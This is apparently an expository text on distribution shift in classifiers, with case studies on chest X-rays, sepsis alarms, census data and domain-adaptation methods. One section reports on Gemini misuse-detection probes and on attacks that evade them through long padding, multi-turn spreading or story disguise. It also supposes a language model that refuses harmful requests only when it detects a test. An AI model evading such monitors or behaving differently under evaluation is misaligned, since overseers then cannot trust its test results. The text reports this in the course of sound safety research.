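Studies of classifiers in hospitals, public records and online services show which kinds of shift occur. Reweighting and feature alignment change how inputs are distributed, so they can help when $P(x)$ changes. If $P(y\mid x)$ changes, for example because two hospitals define a disease differently, a classifier trained at one still uses that hospital's definition at the other, even if the inputs match perfectly.

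### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, simulated a screening task with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

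| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. This gap overstates the loss of accuracy, because the network's AUC was no higher than 0.805 within either of its own hospitals. The mixed set raised the AUC because knowing the hospital helps to rank the images. About 92% of the set's pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of its other images came from NIH. If each pair has one image with pneumonia and one without, a rule that only ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images orders 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of pairs correctly and ties on another 25%. Counting ties as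 half gives an AUC of 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for such a rule.

Zech and colleagues also trained a domain classifier, a network that identifies which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but removing it would not have hidden the source. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

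To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals had inflated the scores, researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
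| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap between the last two columns was statistically significant in every row except the balanced one. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the differences within its column are much less certain. This experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause than the original comparison, because Zech and colleagues deliberately changed the pneumonia rates.

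Aligning the features from Mount Sinai and NIH could stop a network from recognizing the hospital. But with the original pneumonia rates, perfect alignment would force the error rates at the two hospitals to add up to at least 33 percentage points. Balancing the pneumonia rates first avoids this minimum and removes the advantage of recognizing the hospital.

The labels may also explain part of the difference in rates. Zech and colleagues' labelling program for Mount Sinai counted an image as positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Identical images could therefore have different labels.

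### A sepsis alarm

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's electronic health record software, to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, about 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUC was 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the AUC was 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documentation and other data it had reported.

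A summary by Patient Safety Solutions gives a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. In 1,000 stays with 66 cases of sepsis, the model would therefore detect about 22 cases, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms.

Several things had changed at once. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) notes that Epic developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015, while the Michigan data came from 2018 and 2019. The definition of sepsis also differed. According to the NHLBI, a US government health institute, Wong and colleagues used criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes, which the team considers imprecise.

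The study measures how poorly the model performed on the outcome Michigan's researchers considered clinically meaningful. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from the different outcome definition, the passage of time or differences between hospitals. Scoring the same predictions against both definitions would isolate the effect of the definition.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second trains on local data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Because the local data include labelled outcomes, this training can correct for changes in $P(y\mid x)$ as well as $P(x)$.

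*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, based on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. In earlier outside tests of the first version, AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The new results look clearly better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of local training because the type of model, the sepsis definition and the hospitals all changed. The new version still raised many false alarms, and its performance varied considerably between institutions.

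### Matching on later hospital records

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested matching on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Four hours after admission, their networks predicted whether a patient would die within a week, stay for more than three further days, need a ventilator or develop sepsis. The AUC of networks trained on data from 2008–2010 fell most for sepsis, dropping by 0.090 on data from 2017–2019.

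To test matching, Guo and colleagues trained models on data from 2008–2016 and gave the alignment methods data from up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. CORAL, MMD and domain-adversarial training all performed about as well as ordinary training on the same years, with some versions slightly better and some slightly worse. Tuning usually gave the matching term too little weight to have much effect, and increasing the weight didn't help.

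The next table shows the results if doctors act on any predicted sepsis risk above 10% in 100 hypothetical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis.

| Training | Test years | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adversarial alignment | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

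Adding labelled data from 2011–2016 prevented two missed sepsis cases and three false alarms. Alignment prevented one more false alarm. Sepsis affected 10.6% of patients in 2017–2019 and between 10.2% and 12.7% in the earlier periods, so a change in class shares is unlikely to explain why alignment helped so little. New treatments or recording habits might have changed $P(y\mid x)$, but Guo and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

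Domain generalization can work on other medical tasks. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (2026) cites a study by Hai and colleagues in which it was effective at predicting readmissions of diabetic patients across hospitals and populations.

A drop in performance on newer data doesn't prove that time is responsible. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second, more recent set from the same institution, but the two collection periods overlapped for almost eleven months. They also redrew the first set's training portion 200 times to see how much the AUC varied, because the way the data were divided could also matter.

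### How much of a loss comes from each factor

With labels from both source and target, researchers can estimate how much of a loss comes from $P(x)$ and how much from $P(y\mid x)$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, do this with a method from Cai and colleagues. It compares the two labelling rules on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions, using a shared input distribution

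$$Q(x)\propto\frac{P_S(x)\,P_T(x)}{P_S(x)+P_T(x)}.$$

Let $e_S(x)$ and $e_T(x)$ be the classifier's error rates at input $x$ under the source and target labels. The increase in error then splits into three parts:

$$\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_S=\underbrace{E_Q[e_S]-E_S[e_S]}_{\text{change in }P(x)}+\underbrace{E_Q[e_T-e_S]}_{\text{change in }P(y\mid x)}+\underbrace{E_T[e_T]-E_Q[e_T]}_{\text{change in }P(x)}.$$

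Suppose the yard camera's owner changes the schedule as before and also decides that people beyond the fence should count at night. The new definition raises the night error from 12% to 17%, and the two changes together raise the total error from 4% to 14%. On the shared distribution, which has equal numbers of day and night images, the error is 7% under the old labels and 9.5% under the new ones. The total error therefore rises by 3 points in moving from the old distribution to the shared one, 2.5 points in changing the labels, and 4.5 points in moving from the shared distribution to the new one. The new definition accounts for a quarter of the increase.

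Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the method to US census and traffic data. The table shows seven of their source-target pairs. The last column gives $R^2$, which measures how closely target accuracy followed source accuracy across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. It would be 1 if the relationship were exactly linear.

| Prediction | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to $P(y\mid x)$ | $R^2$ |
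|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
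| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last shift was constructed by changing the mix of ages, while the other six arose naturally. In the full study, 169 pairs lost more than 8 points of accuracy. Changes in $P(y\mid x)$ caused most of the loss in 80% or 87% of them (the paper gives both figures). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) extends the study to eight datasets and again finds that such changes dominate.

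On these tables, matching the recorded inputs would therefore leave most of the loss in place. Source accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing an algorithm where $P(y\mid x)$ had changed a lot. These results don't directly test feature alignment, though, because none of the 22 algorithms used it.

Concept shift may be especially common in tables because they leave out variables that affect the outcome. Language could affect income differently in California and Puerto Rico, for example, but the original dataset didn't record how well people spoke English. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added this variable, the loss due to the change in $P(y\mid x)$ fell substantially and all 22 algorithms became more accurate on the Puerto Rico data. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

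The type of shift depends partly on which inputs are available. If the relation between income and the inputs is stable once English proficiency is included, reweighting could correct the remaining difference between California and Puerto Rico, but it can't do so without that variable. Images usually contain most of the information needed for their labels, so Liu, Wang and colleagues expect less concept shift in image data unless the labels are very noisy.

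### Short and long prompts to a language model

Inputs to online services can change so much that the training data contain nothing like them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers that detect when users ask Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers are probes, small models that take the language model's internal activations as input and therefore need very little compute to run.

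Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts. They made the long test prompts by combining requests with public code, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One existing type of probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones.

One likely reason probes miss harmful requests in long prompts is that many of them average over the whole prompt. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 10 and every other token −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above 0. A 100-token harmful request averages 10 on its own, but the average falls to about −1 when 900,000 tokens of ordinary code surround it.

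Adding code to a harmful request is close to pure covariate shift, since the request remains harmful. But reweighting the training data can't help if it contains no requests like these, and aligning its features with those of live traffic would force errors if attacks were much rarer in live traffic than in the training data.

Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probes combine information. One new design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage can still trigger an alarm. Another uses the highest single score from each of several scoring rules. They also tried training on long prompts. The table gives error rates in per cent.

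| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Same type, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest window average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Highest single scores | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, while the window design achieved a similar result using only short ones. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the prompts on which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Other shifts remained difficult. The window design missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42%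 of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

### Telling tests from real use

The long attacks were constructed, so these error rates may not hold for attacks by real users. More generally, transcripts from tests of a language model and transcripts from its normal use come from different distributions. If a domain classifier correctly identifies the source of 90% of transcripts, given equal numbers from each source, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.8.

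Test data can be distinguishable from deployment data without making test results misleading. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified the source of nearly all Indiana images, yet the pneumonia network trained at NIH did almost as well in Indiana as at NIH. The difference matters if it affects the behaviour being tested. For example, a language model that can distinguish a test from real use could refuse harmful requests only during tests, and its test results would then be poor evidence of how it behaves with users.

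Testers could try to remove whatever reveals the test, but this may be hard, judging by the X-rays, where most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. A random sample of real transcripts would match normal use without editing. But if one transcript in 10,000 contained an attack, reviewers would have to read about a million transcripts to find 100 attacks.

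## Alternatives that learn from unlabelled target data

Hospitals and online services collect unlabelled data whenever they use a classifier. Feature alignment uses this data to make the target resemble the source. Other methods use it to find which target inputs belong together, without making the two distributions more alike.

### Self-training

Self-training works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
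2. Use it to predict a label for each target input.
3. Keep predictions with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95, as pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the pseudo-labels, often together with the source data, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first classifier is right on 80% of 1,000 target images, and on 95% of the 500 it is most confident about. The new classifier then learns from 475 correct labels and 25 wrong ones. If it only reproduced those labels, it would correct none of the 25 errors, so many methods also require consistency, meaning that small changes to an image shouldn't change the prediction. FixMatch, for example, takes the pseudo-label from a slightly altered copy of an image and trains the network to predict it from a heavily altered copy.

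Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that consistency can correct wrong pseudo-labels if each class is well enough connected. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes or standard alterations, such as crops, can turn both into the same image. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of target inputs in class $i$, and let $\mathcal N(V)$ contain a set of inputs $V$ and all its neighbours. The class satisfies the expansion condition if, for some $c>1$ and every set $V$ up to a certain size,

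$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

Adding the neighbours of any small group of inputs from a class multiplies the group's share of that class by at least $c$.

For example, suppose a class consists of 100 equally common images, 10 of them have the same wrong pseudo-label, and $c=5$. These 10 have at least 40 neighbours with correct pseudo-labels. If a classifier gives neighbours the same label, keeping the 10 errors means contradicting those 40 correct pseudo-labels, while correcting the errors means contradicting only 10. The consistent classifier that fits the pseudo-labels best is therefore right on the whole class. But if 60 of the 100 images have the wrong pseudo-label, labelling the whole class correctly contradicts 60 pseudo-labels, while giving it the wrong label contradicts only 40. Self-training then spreads the error to images that the first classifier got right.

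The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of every class, and $c$ to exceed 3. If the pseudo-labels have an error rate of $\varepsilon_{\text{pl}}$, the new classifier's error is at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\varepsilon_{\text{pl}}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ limits the share of inputs that a permitted alteration can move into another class. With 20% wrong pseudo-labels in every class, $c=5$ and a negligible $\mu$, the error falls to at most 10%. The theorem gives no guarantee in the example with reversed labels, where every pseudo-label is wrong.

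*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement on the pseudo-labels. It divides each class into subpopulations, such as breeds of dog, and applies the expansion condition to the source and target parts of each subpopulation together. Labels can then spread from source inputs to target inputs through chains of neighbours, even if the first classifier is wrong on the entire target. That classifier only has to give the correct label more often than any other label in each source subpopulation. The subpopulations may also differ in size between source and target, although the bound on the error grows with the largest ratio between a subpopulation's shares of the two.

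Cai and colleagues found that FixMatch beat distribution matching by more than 8% on a task from BREEDS, a benchmark in which source and target contain different subtypes of the same classes, such as different kinds of ape. They also found that adding consistency to matching methods could improve them on Office-31 and Office-Home.

A user can't tell from either theory whether self-training will work on a new dataset, because checking that neighbours share a class requires target labels. Self-training can do worse than ordinary training, as FixMatch did on the hospital slides in WILDS. It is still a common component of newer methods, including most that adapt a model without its source data.

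### Crossing a large shift in small steps

Sometimes a large shift happens gradually, as when a sensor ages. Gradual self-training uses unlabelled data $S_1,\dots,S_T$ from successive stages. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step as

$$h_t=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(h(x),h_{t-1}(x)\big),$$

so each classifier $h_t$ learns from the pseudo-labels of the previous one.

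Suppose two classes each form a narrow cluster, on opposite sides of a central point, and both clusters rotate around that point by 30 degrees per stage. After six stages they have swapped places. If the clusters have the same shape and size, the target inputs have exactly the same distribution as the source inputs, so a matching method has nothing to correct. Yet the source classifier gets every target input wrong, and self-training directly on the target keeps all these errors. Gradual self-training avoids them because both clusters are still on the correct side of the old boundary after each 30-degree rotation, so all the pseudo-labels are right and the new boundary can rotate with the clusters.

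In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested gradual self-training on photographs of American high-school seniors labelled by gender. The source was the first 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935, and the target was 2,000 photographs from 1969 to 1973. The 14,000 photographs in between served as unlabelled intermediate data. The source classifier was right on 98% of new photographs from its own period but only 75% of the target photographs. Self-training directly on the target raised target accuracy to 77%, and gradual self-training raised it to 84%.

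The method needs regularization, which here means limiting the size of the classifier's parameters. Without this limit, training on the pseudo-labels need not change the classifier, because it already predicts them. In the example with turning clusters, the boundary could stay where it was and would cut through the clusters after three stages. Removing regularization lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on the photographs and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotated MNIST digits. More unlabelled data didn't close the gap.

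Errors can also accumulate from step to step. Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss grows at most exponentially with the number of steps, and they construct a case in which it does grow exponentially. In that case, a starting loss of 1% can grow to 16% after ten steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Their guarantee also assumes that class shares stay constant and that each input moves by less than the classifier's margin, the distance between its boundary and the data. Mixing a growing share of target images into the source data doesn't meet the second condition, because each added image is already far from the source, and gradual self-training didn't help when they tried it. The method therefore suits shifts with a real sequence of intermediate data, such as dated photographs, and it can't replace matching when only source and target data are available.

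### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining learns features from unlabelled source and target images together. It makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains a feature extractor to give similar features to copies of the same image and different features to copies of different images. The pretraining objective has no term that measures the distance between source and target. A classifier then trains on the extracted features with the source labels, usually while the extractor continues to train.

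*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses four images to explain why such features can transfer. The source contains sketches of a clock and a butterfly, and the target contains a photograph of each. A small crop of the clock sketch may look much like a small crop of the clock photograph, which connects the two. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the connection between images of the same class in different domains, $\beta$ between images of different classes in the same domain, and $\gamma$ between images that differ in both class and domain. An image's connection to itself has strength $\rho$.

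If the extractor can represent only three features, the form of contrastive learning they analyse keeps the three strongest of the four patterns below. The last column uses invented values of $\rho=10$, $\alpha=3$, $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=1$.

| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 18 |
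| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 10 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 8 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 4 |

Training drops the mixed feature, so only the class feature distinguishes the two sketches. A classifier trained on the sketches therefore relies on the class feature and also classifies both photographs correctly. Yet the domain feature still identifies every image as a sketch or a photograph, so source and target don't match at all. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ swap values, the class feature has strength 4 and the mixed feature has strength 8. Training then keeps the mixed feature, and the classifier misclassifies both photographs.

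The argument therefore requires $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to exceed $\gamma$, so that altering an image is less likely to change both its class and its domain than to change either one alone. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes, assuming for simplicity that connections occur at random with these four probabilities. They cite later work that needs only $\alpha>\gamma$.

The paper also gives an example in which no alteration of a source image can produce two of the six target inputs. Ordinary training and DANN both have optimal solutions that misclassify these two inputs. Contrastive pretraining gets them right because they are connected to other target inputs, which are connected to the source.

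### Do the features match?

Shen and colleagues tested whether transfer requires matching source and target features by comparing features from SwAV, a contrastive method, with features from DANN. Their datasets included Living-17, a BREEDS task with 17 classes of animals, and 40 classes from DomainNet in four styles (sketches, paintings, photographs and clip art), which form 12 source-target pairs.

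They took two groups of images at a time, such as clock sketches and clock photographs, and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to tell them apart. The table gives the classifier's average error, in per cent, on altered test images. A low error means the features keep the groups separate.

| Dataset | Features | Same class, different domain | Same domain, different class | Both different |
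|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | DANN | 18.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Living-17 | SwAV | 12.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| DomainNet | DANN | 13.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| DomainNet | SwAV | 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

On DomainNet, SwAV's features make it almost as easy to tell two domains apart as two classes. The next table gives target accuracy as a percentage. Ordinary training and DANN use the same strong image alterations as the pretraining. SENTRY, a self-training method, uses whichever alterations worked better for it. Entity-30 is another BREEDS task, with a wider range of objects.

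| Task | Ordinary training | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining | Pretraining with extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 pairs | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 | 51.7 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 75.4 | – |

SwAV nearly equalled DANN on DomainNet and beat it on Living-17, although SwAV's features made the domains easier to distinguish on both datasets. For STL-10 → CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues used a different contrastive method, SimCLR, with a model pretrained on CIFAR images. The results in the last column were obtained with extra unlabelled images from related domains, so comparing them with the other methods' results isn't fair.

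These results are good evidence that features can transfer well without matching, but they don't compare a perfect match with no match. If DANN had matched the source and target features of each class perfectly, a classifier that used them to tell source images from target images would be wrong on half of a balanced set. The actual error was 18.0% for DANN and 13.6% for SwAV, so DANN's features were only partly aligned and SwAV's were less so.

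Shen and colleagues' comparison of accuracies favoured the older methods in some ways. They used target labels to choose settings for those methods and trained them for nearly twice as many passes through the data. They tuned SwAV once, without labels, and used almost the same settings for every dataset. But they measured all methods at the end of training, which put SENTRY at a disadvantage. When they stopped training SENTRY at its best source accuracy, it reached 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, ahead of SwAV on both.

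The DomainNet average also combines very different results across pairs of domains. From clip art to photographs, SwAV reached 57.1% and DANN 38.0%. From photographs to sketches, SwAV reached 43.8% and DANN 54.2%. DANN did better on seven of the 12 pairs, so these results don't show that pretraining should always replace alignment.

### What connects the domains

Shen and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the images that connect the domains. They trained a domain classifier on four Living-17 classes and pretrained only on the images it classified most confidently, which connect the domains least. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. This is the best evidence for the connectivity argument, because a difference in the amount of data can't explain the drop.

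The estimated connections also predicted how well SwAV would do on the 12 DomainNet pairs. A formula with two fitted parameters, based on $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$, explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy gains. The formula was much less accurate for DANN and SENTRY. Because it covers only 12 pairs, this result is weaker evidence than the experiment with removed images.

Shen and colleagues also compared the directions in which the features encode class and domain. They trained linear classifiers for each and measured the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between class and domain classifiers averaged less than 0.02, about what two random directions would give in the 2,048 dimensions of a standard ResNet-50. The similarity between source and target classifiers for the same class was 0.40 on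 Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet. A classifier can therefore largely ignore the domain even though the features encode it.

Contrastive pretraining didn't help with the animal photographs in WILDS. Shen and colleagues suggest that their theory might explain such failures, for example if the alterations connect the wrong images, but they didn't test this.

### Self-supervised tasks on both domains

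A self-supervised task takes its labels from the data itself. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. They also train it to predict whether an image is upside down and which part of an image a patch comes from. The network learns these tasks on source and target images while it learns the main task on labelled source images. All the tasks share a feature extractor, and each has its own linear output layer.

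Sun and colleagues call the result alignment because they expect each shared task to bring the domains closer in the direction relevant to that task. In their experiments, the distance between the average source and target features fell during training, although the objective did not include it. They use this distance, together with source error, to decide when to stop training.

The method still aims to match source and target features, but its objective doesn't force them to have the same distribution, so unequal class shares don't automatically force errors. The evidence that the features align is limited, because two very different distributions can have the same average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in principle learn a separate decision boundary for each domain, and they rely on experiments to show that it didn't.

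The choice of task matters, because predicting an image's colours or removing noise from it gave little or no improvement over ordinary training and sometimes made results worse. Sun and colleagues say this is because these tasks must capture brightness and other details of appearance, which often differ between domains. With the three tasks they chose, they reported the best results at the time on four of seven benchmarks.

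They also reported that self-supervised pretraining followed by training on source labels gave almost no benefit. Shen and colleagues found the opposite three years later, probably because the pretraining tasks differed. Contrastive learning with strong alterations connects images across domains, but predicting a rotation does not necessarily do so.

### Adapting during use

Test-time training applies a self-supervised task to new inputs after deployment. To classify an image, the system rotates it, adjusts the feature extractor to predict the angle better, and then classifies the original image with the adjusted network. This requires no target data in advance, but the network must have learned the rotation task during its initial training.

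TENT, a method from 2020, can adapt an ordinary trained network without such a task. Like AdaBN, it updates the normalization statistics, using the current batch of inputs. It then changes only the scale and offset of each normalized feature to reduce the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more confident.

A network can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose the yard camera records an empty yard for hours, and the network gives each image a 90% probability of "no person". Raising the score for "no person" on every input until this probability reaches 99% reduces the entropy of every batch. But the same change lowers the probability of "person" from 80% to 27% for an image of a person that the network would have classified correctly.

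Niu and colleagues reported in 2023 that adaptation can make a network predict the same label for every input when batches are small, mix several kinds of shift or contain mostly one class. Also in 2023, Press and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested eventually did worse than the unadapted network on long sequences of changing corruptions. Resetting the network to its original state at regular intervals worked at least as well as more elaborate methods. TENT is therefore best suited to short periods of use with large batches that contain a mix of classes, and even then a user needs some labelled data to check that it helps.

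### Changing the classifier and leaving the features alone

In *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*, Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapt only the classifier's weights. They build on the observation that labels often depend mainly on the few directions in which the features vary most. For zeros and ones from MNIST, two of 580 directions reproduce the labels almost as well as all 580. The pattern is weaker in some text data, and one set of English sentences needed 231 of 769 directions.

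Let each row of the matrix $\Phi$ contain the features of one source example, let $y$ contain the source labels as −1 or 1, and let $w$ be the weights of a linear classifier. The directions of variation are $v_1,v_2,\dots$ in the source and $\tilde v_1,\tilde v_2,\dots$ in the target, from strongest to weakest, with strengths $\sigma_i$ and $\tilde\sigma_i$. The method minimizes

$$\|\Phi w-y\|^2-\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2(v_i^\top w)^2+\lambda\sum_{i>\tilde k}\tilde\sigma_i^2(\tilde v_i^\top w)^2.$$

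The first term is the squared error on the source. Minimizing it also discourages the classifier from using the source's weaker directions, and the middle term cancels this effect. The last term discourages the classifier from using the target's weaker directions instead. The numbers $k$ and $\tilde k$ set how many strong directions to keep.

Imani and colleagues illustrate the method with an elongated two-dimensional cloud of points, where each point's label depends on which half of the long axis it is nearer to. The target is the same cloud, rotated. If the cloud's standard deviation is three times as large along its long axis as across it, a rotation of 60 degrees makes the source classifier wrong on a sixth of the target. The regularized classifier aligns with the target's long axis and makes no errors. But the unlabelled cloud looks the same after a further half-turn, so the data don't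 determine which end belongs to which class, and the method uses the labelling closer to the source classifier's. After a rotation of 120 degrees, that labelling is wrong for every target input.

In binary tasks with MNIST and USPS, the method was robust to unequal class shares in one domain, unlike domain-adversarial training. It also improved on adversarial methods in sentiment analysis across languages. Because it leaves the features unchanged, it could be combined with methods that learn better ones. The tested tasks are much simpler than the large image benchmarks, so the method's value on those benchmarks is less certain.

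### Adapting without the source data

When privacy rules or storage limits prevent an engineer from keeping the source data, source-free adaptation can start from just the trained source model and unlabelled target data. The source and target data can't be matched directly, but some methods try to reconstruct the source's structure from the model. Others use pseudo-labels, similarities between target inputs or penalties on uncertain predictions. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *COSMO* that the source model's errors can influence all these signals, so adaptation may reinforce those errors when the shift is large.

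Newer methods therefore add a vision-language model such as CLIP, which provides a second prediction for each image. The table gives target accuracy in per cent from Li and colleagues' comparison. In VisDA-C, the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs. All results involving CLIP use the same version of it.

| Method | Uses CLIP | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
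| Source model, no adaptation | No | 59.3 | 49.0 |
| SHOT (2020) | No | 71.9 | 82.7 |
| TPDS (2024) | No | 73.5 | 87.6 |
| CLIP alone, no adaptation | Yes | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| ProDe (2025) | Yes | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| VSFOT (2026) | Yes | 85.3 | 90.6 |
| COSMO (2026) | Yes | 86.4 | 91.4 |

Adaptation without CLIP greatly improved on the source model. TPDS, for example, gained 38.6 points on VisDA-C. But on Office-Home, CLIP beat TPDS by 5.6 points without using the source model or adapting to the target. COSMO gained another 7.3 points on Office-Home and 4.1 on VisDA-C. Much of the recent progress on Office-Home therefore comes from CLIP's broad training, and adaptation adds a smaller but still useful gain.

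COSMO combines the two models' predictions separately for each image. With $K$ classes and a prediction of entropy $H$, a model's influence is proportional to $\log K-H$, so the more confident model has more influence. If the source model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and CLIP gives it 0.3, with "dog" as the only alternative, the source model gets 82% of the influence and the combined probability of "cat" is about 0.84. COSMO then trains CLIP's text prompts and a copy of the source model on the combined predictions, which it updates during training. It limits how far the more confident predictions can move from their starting point, so that adaptation doesn't overwrite the source model's correct answers.

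Confidence is an imperfect guide here too, and Li and colleagues don't treat it as an estimate of accuracy. If the source model predicts the wrong label with high confidence and CLIP predicts the right one with low confidence, the combined prediction will usually be wrong, and both models will learn from it.

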